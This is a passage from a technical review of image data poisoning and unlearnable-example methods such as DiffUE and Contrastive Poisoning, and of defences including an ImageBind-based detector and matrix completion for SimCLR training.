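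The size of DiffUE's changes is uncertain. Meerza and colleagues chose a limit for $z$ that corresponds to a maximum shift of 4 levels per pixel, based on a test that changed 50 of the 512 numbers. But they also report a signal-to-noise ratio of 32.9 decibels on ImageNet, which corresponds to a typical change of about 5.8 levels. A typical change can't exceed the maximum, so the two figures can't describe the same images. The ratio they give for ordinary error-minimising noise is also slightly too low for its stated limit of 8 levels, so the problem may be in how they calculated the ratios.

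DiffUE resisted LUE even though LUE was not part of the optimisation. A trainer could also adapt, for example by using a purifier trained to undo small changes in lighting and tone.

SimCLR might resist these changes without a purifier. Its augmentations randomly alter brightness, contrast and colour, and many of DiffUE's changes are of this kind. DiffUE also optimises the noise for a classifier's loss, and most poisons made that way barely harm SimCLR. Meerza and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers.

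### Detecting poisoned images

In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) propose a detector that checks large image collections before training, so that poisoned images can be left out. A pretrained network called ImageBind turns each image into features, and a standard classifier uses them to label the image as clean or poisoned. They tried four types of classifier, each trained on 10% to 50% of the data, and tested the resulting twenty detectors on 176,200 images from three datasets. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, worked best.

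The classifier needs examples of both clean and poisoned images, so the trainer must already know what kind of attack to expect. Gupta and Passerone plan for this by adding a detector for each new attack. They tested on three adversarial attacks, so it is unclear whether the same features would reveal Contrastive Poisoning.

Detection can't help much when every image is poisoned, because nothing remains to train on. It helps most when clean images are a small minority. With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by sample-wise noise, leaving out the poisoned images raised SimCLR's accuracy by 11.5 points. A detector that caught 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly rejected 5% of the clean ones would keep 4,750 clean images and 2,250 poisoned ones, so about a third of the training set would be poisoned. When poisoned images made up half the set or less, they lowered SimCLR's accuracy by at most 1.5 points,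 so even an imperfect detector could provide most of the benefit of removing every poisoned image.

A trainer who detects sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning may do better to keep all the images and apply matrix completion than to discard the poisoned ones. Matrix completion reached 85.6% accuracy with every image poisoned, 15 percentage points more than training on only the clean tenth of the images.

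A trainer could use the alignment gap between clean and poisoned images to test for poisoning without having any poisoned examples. The trainer would measure how closely the encoder matches views of each of a few hundred new, unlabeled photographs. If it matched views of the training images far better, it might have learned to detect noise. Some gap is normal because the encoder has never seen the new photographs, so the trainer would need to compare it with the gap for an encoder trained on clean data. He et al. measured the alignment gap to explain how the attack works and didn't try it as a detector.
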